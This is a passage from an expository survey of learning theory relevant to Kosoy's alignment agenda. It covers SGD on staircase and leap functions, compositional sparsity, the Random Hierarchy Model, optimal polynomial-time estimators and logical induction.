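2. The product y·x₂ contains the term x₁, whose average with σ′(w·x) is roughly proportional to w₁. So w₂ starts to grow once w₁ is large.
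3. The product y·x₃ contains the term x₁x₂, so w₃ grows at a rate proportional to w₁w₂, once both of those are large.

When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, w₁ grows at a rate proportional to w₂w₃. Both weights start at about 1/√d, so in 1,000 dimensions their product is only about 0.001. The same is true for the other two bits, so the network has to find all three at once.

A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be put in an order where each adds at most one new bit. Both x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ qualify, but x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not. Abbe and colleagues prove that a wide network with one hidden layer can learn a function from order d samples only if the function has this property. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the weight w₂ can grow only if w₃ is nonzero, and vice versa. In the limit of large d both start at zero, so they stay there for any fixed amount of training.

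The property is also sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. An exception is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this function unchanged, so in the same limit each unit's weights on x₁ and x₂ stay equal, and so do its weights on x₃ and x₄. The network then can't distinguish x₁x₃, which is in the target, from x₂x₃, which isn't. Slightly different coefficients would break the symmetry.

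### Leaps

*Leap complexity* extends this idea to terms that add several bits at once. A function's leap is the smallest L for which its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most L new bits. For Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, and a new coordinate counts as many times as its polynomial's degree. The leap of z³ − 3z is therefore 3, the same as its information exponent.

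In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz conjecture that online SGD on squared error needs order d^(L−1) steps, or order d if L is 1, up to logarithmic factors. The conjecture covers fully connected networks of any depth, for almost all functions of a fixed number of coordinates. It requires starting weights that favour no direction, which excludes the specially built networks that emulate other learning algorithms. Without constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples for d = 1,000 are:

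| Target | Leap | Linear methods | Online SGD | Status of the SGD figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 10⁹ | 10³ | Proved for random bits |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 10⁹ | 10³ | Conjectured |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | Conjectured for random bits, proved for Gaussian inputs |

The proof for larger leaps covers Gaussian inputs, one hidden layer and a restricted set of polynomials, mainly sums of nested terms in which each term contains all the factors of the one before. Abbe and colleagues show that the first-layer weights pick up the relevant coordinates one group at a time. They also prove lower bounds of order d^L for random bits and d^(L/2) for Gaussian inputs, but these bounds are for correlational queries and don't strictly apply to online SGD.

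In one experiment, a network of 300 sigmoid units was trained on inputs of d = 100 random bits. The target function was the sum of four products, taken over the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error fell in separate drops with long plateaus between them. The network found the first bit in roughly d steps, each of the next two groups of four bits in roughly d³ steps, and the last five bits in roughly d⁴ steps.

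Adding terms can thus make a target easier to learn. Under the conjecture, learning the product of six bits takes on the order of d⁵ steps, or ten billion for d = 100. If the target also includes the product of the first three bits, the number of steps drops to the order of d², or ten thousand.

Transforming the labels doesn't help when the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone. The labels take only two values, so any transformation of them is a multiple of the original label plus a constant. With the Gaussian polynomials, by contrast, the large information exponents came from the training method.

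Kernel methods with iterative reweighting, like neural networks, can learn staircase functions. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) fits a kernel method several times and reweights the coordinates between fits. With slightly more than d^p samples, the method learns the part of a sparse polynomial that is reachable by leaps of at most p in a constant number of rounds. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₃x₄x₆ and p = 1, it learns every term except the last.

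### Several directions and deeper networks

A *multi-index* target depends on a few unknown directions of the input. For Gaussian inputs, *The Generative Leap* (2025) splits these directions into groups that a learner can find one after another, and extends the generative exponent to this sequence of groups. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) reports that the extended exponent also appears in lower bounds for statistical queries and low-degree polynomials.

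Many multi-index targets need little data. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) cites a method that transforms the labels and learns polynomials of fixed degree in a constant number of directions from order d samples, up to logarithms, where d is the input dimension. That method differs from ordinary gradient training. An earlier result for neural networks needed order d² samples, or a million in 1,000 dimensions. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) shows that standard networks trained by gradient descent can learn from close to the minimum number of samples, which is proportional to d.

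Targets that sum several similar hidden units can still be hard to learn. A learner may find the space that the units share long before it can tell them apart, and *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* shows that telling them apart can also have a large computational-statistical gap. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026) moves beyond Gaussian inputs to log-concave ones, which also include uniform distributions on convex shapes.

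Less is known about deeper networks, and the leap conjecture remains unproved for them. The conjecture as stated does not cover transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because they are not fully connected networks. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient step if the training data also include the parities of smaller groups of bits. These extra labels help in a similar way to the lower steps of a staircase.

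### Assumptions and practice

The main theorems rest on the following assumptions.

| Result | Inputs | Architecture | Starting weights | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues, constant kernel | Any finite dataset | Fully connected, any depth, unlimited width, smooth activation | Independent Gaussian | Infinitely small steps on all the data |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, dᵏ samples | Uniform on a sphere | Any kernel that treats all directions alike | None | Kernel regression |
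| Ben Arous and colleagues, d^(k−1) samples | Gaussian for the Hermite formula | One unit with the correct activation | Random, with positive overlap | Each example once, tuned step size |
| Damian and colleagues, d^(k*/2) samples | Gaussian | No network | None | Transformed labels, then a spectral method |
| Abbe and colleagues, staircases | Independent fair bits | One wide hidden layer | Small and symmetric; zero in the first layer for the positive results | Each example once; one layer at a time for the positive results |
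| Abbe and colleagues, leaps | Gaussian | One hidden layer, smooth activation | First layer ±1/√d at random, second layer tiny | Each example once, one layer at a time, weights kept within bounds |

Some of these conditions are much further from practice than others. The general staircase theorem uses the activation function (1 + x)^L with L = 2^(8P), where P is the number of relevant bits, so L is about 17 million for three bits. No one would use this function in practice, though the proof also works for almost any polynomial of the same degree. A plain staircase needs only a smooth activation function with nonzero derivatives at zero. Training one layer at a time also seems to serve only to simplify the proofs, since the plateaus still appeared in the experiment with four products, where both layers were trained together with a constant step size.

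A more serious concern is that inputs such as pixels and words are neither Gaussian nor independent, which can make learning easier. If each bit is +1 with probability 0.75, the label x₁x₂x₃ has a covariance of about 0.19 with each of its three bits and none with the others. A learner can then identify all three bits from simple averages, so the leap no longer measures how hard the label is to learn. A theorem about fair bits can therefore overstate how much data a natural task requires.

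Most of these results also fix the number of relevant coordinates while d grows. A large number can cause problems. In an example from Abbe and colleagues, the target is a sum of P single bits with different coefficients, plus the product of many of the same bits. Its leap is 1, and SGD soon finds the bits. But the network must then represent a parity of perhaps dozens of them, which may be hard for an ordinary architecture. A hypothesis class rich enough for Kosoy's purposes would need to include targets with many relevant parts, so its learner would have to do more than find those parts.

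## Compositional structure as an explanation of deep learning

Natural tasks seem to be built from simple parts. In an image of a car, for example, edges form shapes, shapes form wheels and windows, and these form the car. A popular explanation of deep learning's success is that the functions we want to learn have this structure, that deep networks can represent such functions with few parameters, and that gradient descent finds those parameters. Theorists have proved much more about representing these functions than about learning them with gradient descent.

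### Representing a function built from parts

Consider a function of eight numbers that combines them in pairs:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_8)=h_7\big(h_5(h_1(x_1,x_2),h_2(x_3,x_4)),\ h_6(h_3(x_5,x_6),h_4(x_7,x_8))\big)$$

It forms a binary tree with seven nodes, each of which has only two inputs. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, compare how many units a network needs to approximate functions of n variables to within ε everywhere. If all that is known is that a function has m bounded derivatives, a shallow network, meaning one with a single hidden layer, needs on the order of

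$$\varepsilon^{-n/m}\ \text{ units, while a deep network shaped like the tree needs }\ (n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}$$

for a tree function whose nodes are equally smooth. With m = 1, ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, eight variables take 100 million units in the shallow network and 700 in the deep one. For 32 variables, the numbers are 10³² and 3,100.

The proof for deep networks approximates each node separately, which takes ε^(−2/m) units because a node has only two inputs. The derivative bounds prevent a node from magnifying errors in its inputs, so each level of the tree adds at most ε to the total error.

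These two rates don't prove that tree functions need depth. The shallow rate is the best possible for arbitrary smooth functions, but tree functions are a small subset of those, and some are easy for shallow networks. The sum of the inputs is one example, and the parity of n bits is another. Parity is a tree of n − 1 two-bit parities, but it depends only on the number of ones, so a single hidden layer of about n ReLU units can compute it.

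Proving that depth is necessary requires a function that shallow networks cannot approximate. Matus Telgarsky's examples can be built from a "tent", a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two ReLU units compute it. Applying the tent twice gives two peaks, and three times gives four. Applying it twenty times gives 524,288 peaks and takes twenty layers of two units each. A shallow ReLU network can change slope only once per unit, so it needs about a million units to reproduce the same curve. Telgarsky's general theorem separates networks with on the order of k³ layers from networks with on the order of k. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) note in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that the theorem relies on extreme oscillations, which makes it weak evidence about photographs or sentences.

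In an experiment closer to practice, Poggio and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, and the network normally uses the same weights for every patch. A five-layer network that kept the small patches but used separate weights for each one still did much better than fully connected networks with two or five layers. The advantage therefore came mainly from combining local parts of the image, and much less from sharing weights.

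### Every feasible function is sparse

*Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* (Poggio and Fraser, 2024) defines the parts more generally. A function of d inputs is *compositionally sparse* if it is a composition of polynomially many functions, each depending on at most a constant number of variables. Several of these functions may use the output of the same earlier one, so the structure need not be a tree.

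Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) claim in *Position* that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. For functions of real numbers, they also require that a small change in the input never changes the output disproportionately. Their proof uses the standard fact that any polynomial-time computation can be written as a circuit of polynomially many logic gates, each with a bounded number of inputs. The gates are the parts from which the function is composed. Conversely, evaluating such a circuit takes polynomial time, so for functions of bits, efficient computability and compositional sparsity are equivalent.

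*On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) calls depth mathematically necessary to represent these functions efficiently. This claim is too strong, because sums and parities are compositionally sparse and shallow networks can represent both with few units.

The equivalence makes it almost certain that natural tasks are compositionally sparse, but only because the property is so weak. Recognizing a car, for example, is feasible to compute, since people do it. Pseudorandom functions are also feasible to compute, and therefore compositionally sparse, yet no polynomial-time learner can predict them from examples. Compositional sparsity therefore cannot explain why networks learn natural tasks. Danhofer and colleagues accept that learning arbitrary sparse functions is infeasible if one-way functions exist. Poggio and Fraser leave open whether training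 can find a sparse structure that fits the target, and suggest that finding it may be the main challenge in machine learning.

In reply to the hardness results, Danhofer and colleagues point out that many narrower classes are learnable, such as staircase functions. They also cite a method that learns any sum of s parities of n bits from on the order of s²n examples. But that figure does not measure running time, and gradient descent struggles to find even a single parity, the simplest case.

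A network's architecture can also supply part of the structure in advance, as in a convolutional network. This helps limit overfitting too. Poggio and Fraser quote a bound on a standard measure of the capacity to overfit. In that bound, a layer whose units each use only 9 of 900 possible inputs contributes a tenth as much as a fully connected layer with weights of the same overall size.

In the most ambitious part of their reply, Danhofer and colleagues argue that a learner can acquire any efficiently computable function if it has a training set for each of the function's parts. They conjecture that this is why it helps a language model to write out intermediate steps before answering (chain of thought), and they think ordinary text contains many such steps. They also cite interpretability research by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state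 containing Dallas, the model first formed an internal representation of Texas and then produced "Austin".

If this reply is right, learning depends mostly on something other than sparsity, because a learner could also learn a pseudorandom function, one gate at a time, if the data included the output of every gate. Explaining how networks learn without those outputs requires some further property of natural tasks.

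### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, looked for that property with artificial data. In their Random Hierarchy Model, each class label generates inputs through L levels of rules. At each level, a symbol can turn into any of m different strings of s symbols from the level below. These strings are called synonyms, and no string belongs to two symbols. The rules are random but fixed, and each example comes from choosing among the synonyms at random. An instance with two classes, L = 2, s = 2 and m = 3 could have these rules:

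| Symbol | Synonyms |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | ab, ac, ba |
| Class 2 | aa, cb, cc |
| a | xx, yz, zy |
| b | xy, yx, zz |
| c | xz, yy, zx |

Class 1 might turn into ab, and ab into yzxy. The learner sees the input yzxy and the label "class 1", but never the symbols a, b and c in between. This instance has only 54 possible inputs. With eight classes, three levels and eight synonymous pairs for each class or symbol, an input has eight letters and there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, possibilities.

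Deep networks needed far fewer examples than that. For n_c classes, convolutional networks with L + 1 layers reduced their error to a tenth of the error of random guessing after about

$$P^*=n_c\,m^L$$

examples. This comes to 4,096 for the instance with eight classes. With five levels instead of three, the formula gives 262,144 examples out of about 8 × 10²⁸ possible inputs. Fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results.

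Networks with a single hidden layer did much worse. On the two-level instances that Cagnetta and colleagues tested, these networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs just to bring the error down to 70 per cent of chance. Depth alone was not enough. Deep networks trained in the tangent-kernel regime, where the features hardly change, also needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy.

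The deep networks succeed because synonyms have the same statistical relation to the label. In the small instance, xx, yz and zy all stand for a, so an input that begins with any of them belongs to class 1 with the same probability, 2/3. Inputs that begin with a synonym of b always belong to class 1, and inputs that begin with a synonym of c always belong to class 2. A learner can therefore group the pairs by how often they occur with each class. It can then replace every pair with the name of its group, which halves the length of the input, and repeat the procedure one level up.

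Each additional level of random choices weakens the relation between the label and the lowest-level strings. If each level has v symbols, the frequency of a string within a class typically differs from its average by a fraction of about √(mv/m^L). With P examples, sampling noise changes the measured frequency by a fraction of about √(n_c·mv/P). The noise becomes smaller than this difference once P exceeds n_c·m^L, which is the number of examples the deep networks needed. At about the same number, the networks' second and later layers became insensitive to swaps between lowest-level synonyms.

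In another experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that every string was equally common in all classes. Deep convolutional networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. The simplest example of such rules is parity, in which 0 turns into 00 or 11, and 1 turns into 01 or 10. The architecture still fits the hierarchy, but no small part of the input gives any information about the label. For gradient descent, correlations between small parts of the input and the label matter at least as much as the hierarchy.

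It is less certain whether natural data have similar correlations. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per symbol. Their formula gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to the number modern networks need. But they chose values that seemed reasonable rather than measuring them in photographs. With five levels and ten synonyms, the formula would give a million examples.

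### Training one layer at a time

A proof that gradient descent learns a hierarchy must account for many layers changing at once. In 2018, Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz avoided this problem with an algorithm that alternates between gradient descent and clustering similar patches, as a learner would group synonyms.

Ren and colleagues prove that a convolutional network trained one layer at a time, with no clustering step, can learn a Random Hierarchy Model in polynomially many gradient steps. It needs about m^L examples, though the exponent is slightly larger than L. The rules don't have to be random, but they must avoid certain degenerate patterns. Each layer computes fixed random features of a patch and trains a linear map on top of them. When the bottom layer learns to predict the label, it gives synonyms nearly the same output, so the next layer can use these outputs in place of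 the hidden symbols.

The theorem assumes that the designer knows s and has built the network to match the tree. It also proves only half of the proposed separation between deep and shallow networks. The other half, that shallow networks need exponentially many examples, is still supported only by experiments and heuristic arguments.

Ren and colleagues suggest that training one layer at a time works for other hierarchies too if the label correlates with the low-level parts and fitting the label gives a layer features that later layers can use. They add that a low layer must not fit high-level structure with its crude features, because later layers couldn't repair the resulting errors. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li studied hierarchies of quadratic functions in which this last condition fails. Training corrects their network's lower layers while the higher ones are learning, but the proof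 requires a highly specialized training algorithm.

*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) studies hierarchical targets with Gaussian inputs. In this setting, gradient descent turns one high-dimensional problem into a series of lower-dimensional ones, and deep networks need far fewer examples than shallow ones. However, Ren and colleagues describe the guarantee as partial and conditional for the class of targets meant to require any given depth.

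### Help with the steps in between

Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proves that a residual network can learn hierarchies of any depth in polynomial time, assuming that each example has many labels. A photograph might have the labels "curved line", "wheel" and "car". The simplest labels depend on the sign of a low-degree polynomial in the input, and each of the others depends in the same way on simpler labels. The learner isn't told which labels are the simple ones. Each layer of the network adds its output to its input, and SGD trains the layers one at a time.

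Every circuit of polynomial size has a hierarchy of this kind that includes the circuit's output among its labels. Earlier theorems covered only circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input size. For the parity of 50 bits, the extra labels could be the parities of the first two bits, the first three, and so on. Each depends on only one earlier label and one new bit, so a learner never has to find all 50 positions at once.

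Daniely argues that people naturally supply such labels. He models the brain as a layered circuit and each label as a majority vote among k randomly chosen neurons in one layer. With enough labels for every layer, they form a learnable hierarchy. For k = 3, 100 neurons per layer and all 100-bit inputs, the theorem requires more than about 60,000 labels per layer on every example, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. He notes that a training example in practice usually has just one label. He also expects that learning from the final label alone would be intractable if the circuit computed a cryptographic function.

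Easier versions of a task can take the place of extra labels. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025), a transformer had to apply several functions one after another. It learned to apply four when its 100,000 training examples were a mixture of chains of one, two and four functions, but failed when all the examples had four. In another experiment, a five-layer transformer trained on chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and finally 16 functions learned the longest chains perfectly. Each stage could build on the last because each chain was made of two chains of the previous length.

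Large collections of text probably provide both kinds of help, since they contain worked solutions and easy problems alongside hard ones. How much help a learner needs is one of the open questions Danhofer and colleagues list.

### Rival explanations

Cagnetta and colleagues doubt that lying near a smooth, low-dimensional surface is enough to make natural data learnable. They cite an estimate that the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of about ten million images, have an effective dimension of about 50. Learning a generic function in 50 dimensions would take more than 10²⁰ examples. Kernel methods can also exploit smoothness and low dimension, so neither property explains why deep networks often do better than kernels. A network with one hidden layer can learn targets that depend on only a few directions of the input, so that kind of structure doesn't explain the advantage of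 depth.

Data from the Random Hierarchy Model need not have any of these properties. Its inputs can include every possible string, changing one letter can change the label, and the label depends on all the letters. Deep networks can therefore learn from data that lacks these properties, though natural data may still have them. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that low-dimensional surfaces and compositional structure may both be part of the explanation.

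Other explanations start from the network's parameters instead of the data. Many settings of the parameters compute the same function, and simple functions often have more settings than complicated ones. For example, the tiny network f(x) = abx has two parameters, each between −1 and 1. About 5.6 per cent of settings give a slope within 0.01 of zero, compared with 0.7 per cent for a slope within 0.01 of ½. A random setting is therefore eight times as likely to give a function close to zero, which is simpler because it doesn't depend on x. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis reported in 2018 that larger networks with random weights also favour functions with short descriptions. This *simplicity bias* works like Occam's razor if training preserves it.

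Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* studies the same effect in Bayesian learning. Suppose the share of parameter settings whose expected error is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. Over n examples, a Bayesian learner's total log loss then exceeds that of the best setting by about λ ln n. The learner therefore favours settings that fit worse but have a smaller λ, as long as the extra total loss is less than the reduction in λ times ln n. In an ordinary statistical model λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much smaller, which helps explain why networks with many parameters don't always overfit.

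Simplicity bias and singular learning theory address which solution a learner should prefer, but not how long it takes to find one. For example, an ideal Bayesian learner with a prior over network weights could identify a noisy parity from a modest number of examples, but gradient descent may not find it in feasible time. These theories may therefore explain why networks generalize well once they fit the data, while correlations between parts and labels explain how training makes progress at all.

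### Kosoy's conjecture

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls it plausible that deep learning algorithms, such as those that train transformers, already learn with a frugal universal prior. If so, a rigorous theory of what networks tend to learn and why they generalize could reveal that prior.

To confirm the conjecture, someone would have to show that deep learning meets Kosoy's four requirements. They would need to describe the hypothesis class and its weights, then prove that trained networks predict about as well as a learner that uses this prior. Simplicity bias is some evidence that the weights favour short descriptions, and the wide range of tasks language models can do suggests that the class is rich.

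There is much less evidence about planning, because the theorems on hierarchies are about predicting labels. The Random Hierarchy Model allows one simple kind of planning. An agent that knows the rules can produce an input of class 1 by starting from the label and applying the rules downwards, which takes time proportional to the length of the input. But this works because each symbol expands independently of the others. In a circuit whose gates share inputs, finding an input that produces a desired output is NP-hard.

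These theorems are also far from meeting the requirement of a regret bound. Their learners receive examples from a fixed source, while an agent's data depend on its own actions, and exploring can be harder than predicting.

Kosoy gives two reasons not to prioritize this research. It already gets a lot of attention in mainstream academia, and a major breakthrough could make AI systems much more capable. She adds that the second concern may also apply to other parts of her agenda. She still thinks it is reasonable for alignment researchers who are especially well placed to do this work, provided they have the discipline and judgement to withhold results when necessary.

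## Probabilities for the results of computations

An agent that can't finish a computation in time can still assign probabilities to its possible results. For example, a short program can compute the 87,653rd decimal digit of π, but a person who hasn't run it can reasonably give each of the ten digits a probability of 10 per cent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this uncertainty, which thinking can remove, with uncertainty about a hidden coin toss, which requires an observation to resolve.

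Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about computations. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because every statement implies every true statement. The agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. In general, every provable statement gets probability one, so an ideal Bayesian knows the result of every computation in advance.

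People can assign probabilities without such knowledge. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) gives the example of a friend who sees the number plate 7614829 and offers ten to one that the number isn't prime. About one in 16 numbers of that size is prime. This one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to nearly a quarter. The bet is therefore worth taking at those odds, although it loses, since 7614829 is 271 × 28099.

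### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

A single question can't show whether an estimate was reasonable, because some program simply contains the right answer. Kosoy and Appel therefore work with infinite families of questions. For each size k there is a probability distribution over questions x, and a function f gives the correct answer, for example 1 for yes and 0 for no. An estimator P is a program that returns a number in time polynomial in k. In the simplest version of their definition, P is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

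$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big]+\varepsilon(k)$$

where ε is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/k^d for every fixed d. Squared error is a suitable measure because it favours accurate probabilities. If an event has probability p and the estimator answers q, the expected error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q = p.

The definition of an optimal estimator is based on a property of conditional expectation. Suppose someone rolls a die and reveals only whether the result is odd or even. The conditional expectations, 3 for odd and 4 for even, have the least average squared error of all guesses that depend only on what the guesser knows. An optimal estimator takes the whole question as input and is limited only by time. Its guesses are the best of all those that a program can compute in polynomial time.

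Kosoy and Appel prove that such estimates behave much like probabilities. Under suitable conditions, the estimates for mutually exclusive events add up, and those for independent events multiply. The estimates are also calibrated. Among questions with estimates between 0.7 and 0.8, the share whose answer is "yes" lies in that range to within √(ε/α), where α is the fraction of all questions that receive such estimates. If ε is one in a million and α is 1 per cent, the margin is 0.01.

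Optimal estimators are also essentially unique. The error of the average of two estimators P₁ and P₂ is E[(P₁ − P₂)²]/4 less than the mean of their errors. If two optimal estimators differed by more than a negligible amount, their average would therefore have a lower error than either.

### An example with a one-way permutation

A one-way permutation g is a one-way function that maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings, with no two inputs sharing an output. Suppose someone draws two random n-bit strings x and y, and gives g(x) and y to the estimator. The question is whether x and y both have a one in an odd number of positions. If x is 10110 and y is 11010, they share ones in positions 1 and 4, so the answer is no. The answer is the label of y in the parity problem with x as the secret, but the estimator gets g(x) instead of labelled examples.

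Since g never gives two strings the same output, g(x) determines x, and the answer is not random once the question is known. A reasoner with unlimited time would invert g and make no errors. For a polynomial-time reasoner, the constant estimate ½ is optimal, with an error of ¼. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose an efficient rival has an error of at most ¼ − δ, where δ is not negligible.
2. Build a guesser that says "odd" with whatever probability the rival assigns to it. The guesser is wrong with probability at most √(¼ − δ), which is at most ½ − δ. With δ = 0.01, it is right at least 51 per cent of the time.
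3. By a theorem of Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, such a guesser makes it possible to recover x from g(x) with more than negligible probability. If the guesser were always right, this would be simple, because a string y with a single one reveals one bit of x. Their method also works for a guesser that is only slightly better than chance.
4. This contradicts the assumption that g is one-way.

An estimator can do better than the constant ½ by checking whether y contains only zeros, in which case the answer is certainly no. This case has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the improvement is negligible.

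### When an optimal estimator exists

Some families of questions have no optimal estimator. Suppose all questions of the same size have the same answer, either 0 or 1, but no efficient program can work out which answer goes with which size. One trivial estimator always outputs 0 and another always outputs 1, so at every size one of them is exactly right. An optimal estimator would have to do nearly as well as whichever of the two is right at each size, so it would have to be almost perfect, and by assumption no efficient program is.

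Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimators always exist if programs may use *advice*, a string that depends on the size of the question but not on the question itself. Their construction adds a time budget t and uses as advice the program of about log₂ t bits with the lowest error when run for t steps. Using this advice is quick, but finding it may take a great deal of computation or even be impossible for any algorithm.

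Their other existence theorem replaces this advice with samples. It applies when an efficient program can generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. This is possible for the one-way permutation because we can choose x and y first, then compute both g(x) and the answer. The estimator tries every program of up to about log₂ t bits on a set of samples, picks the one with the smallest squared error, and runs it on the real question.

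This construction takes polynomial time in t, but it is slow. For yes-or-no questions and t = 1,000,000, it runs about a million programs of up to 19 bits on each of 722 samples, for up to a million steps per run. At a billion steps a second, that takes nearly nine days. It would consider a 100-bit program only once t reached about 10³⁰, so the running time is exponential in program length, as in Levin search.

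Both theorems also use a weaker definition of optimality than the one above. The allowed gap to a rival can shrink as slowly as 1/log t, so raising the budget from a million steps to a trillion may only halve the gap. By this standard, the estimator counts as certain of any answer that a program can compute in quasipolynomial time.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues assign probabilities to all sentences of a formal language, including those that no one can prove or refute. They start from the Dutch book argument, a traditional defence of probability theory. It holds that a rational agent's probabilities should never let a bookmaker sell it a set of bets that is sure to lose. But a bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that the agent doesn't can do this. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore protect the agent only against bookmakers with limited computing time.

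In logical induction, the agent's probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. Each day, a slow process adds newly proved theorems to a public list, and traders see the prices and decide what to buy and sell. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems on the list. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

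A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B can be proved. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, ten shares of each together cost $5 and are worth at least $10. A trader that could keep buying at these prices would exploit the market, so a logical inductor has to correct the prices.

Traders must also change their orders gradually as prices change. Otherwise, a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it was not. If the trader's orders change gradually, there is a price near 50 cents at which it neither buys nor sells.

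Two theorems illustrate what the criterion implies. The first concerns an efficient program that writes out one theorem a day, where the proofs may be extremely long. For example, the nth theorem could state that a certain slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof takes to appear. If such prices fell below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make at least 10 cents and repeat forever.

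The other theorem is about sequences with no pattern that an efficient trader can use. An example is a sequence of claims that certain extremely late digits of π are 7. If a tenth of these claims are true and no efficient method picks out a subsequence with a different frequency, their prices approach 10 cents. If the prices stayed at 15 cents, a trader could gain an average of 5 cents on each share it sold.

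Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by combining the traders into one large trader and searching for prices at which it cannot make a significant profit. The search alone is impractical, because ten sentences with prices in whole cents already give about 10²⁰ combinations. Traders also join one per day, so the trader that detects a particular pattern may join very late. If it is 10³⁰th on the list, it makes no trades before day 10³⁰.

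No logical inductor can have a computable bound on how long its prices take to settle for every sentence. Prices approach $1 for theorems and $0 for refutable sentences, so an algorithm could use such a bound to tell the two apart by checking each sentence's price after it had settled. For theories as strong as ordinary arithmetic, no algorithm that halts on every sentence can do this.

### Kosoy's criticisms

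*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares logical induction with what an agent would need if it could choose which programs to run. Kosoy has four criticisms:

- Logical induction guarantees good beliefs, but an agent needs a guarantee about the reward it earns.
- Its guarantees hold only in the limit, without useful rates of convergence. She expects learning from a fixed sequence of theorems to be "astronomically inefficient" compared with choosing informative computations.
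- It is not concerned with computational complexity, whereas her aim is a model that is feasible to run.
- It does not use what it has learned to improve its own way of learning.

Garrabrant and colleagues conceded most of this in 2016. They describe their algorithm as inefficient and impractical, with poor convergence bounds and no way of selecting which questions to reason about. In its defence, they argue that one criterion implies many properties that earlier writers had asked for separately. Of the 17 such properties they list, the algorithm satisfies 12, two by design and ten as consequences. They also note that the definition of an efficient trader is adjustable. For example, restricting traders to quadratic time would give a faster inductor that detects fewer patterns.

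*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists a logical inductor's properties, including strong trust in its own reasoning. This theorem comes closest to answering Kosoy's objection about self-improvement, but the objection stands because expecting one's later beliefs to be more accurate doesn't change the procedure that produces them.

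Appel and Kosoy's 2025 regret theory also relies on a betting market. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can constrain a forecast without determining it, much as the theorem "A or B" requires the prices of A and B to add up to at least $1 without determining either price. In both theories, a bettor that knows the constraint profits when the market violates it. Appel and Kosoy also bound regret, which addresses the complaints about reward and rates for the environments they study, but not the complaint about feasibility.

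### How much is there to learn about mathematics?

No program that always halts can predict the results of all computations, so an agent can keep learning new mathematical facts forever. Kosoy has asked whether most of these facts are meaningful or essentially noise, using the idea behind sophistication, which separates the structured part of a description from its random part. The question is whether a single algorithm, given an infinite sequence of random bits, can determine the result of every computation, including whether it halts. If so, computable mathematics would contain only a finite amount of meaningful information, namely the algorithm, and everything else would be noise.

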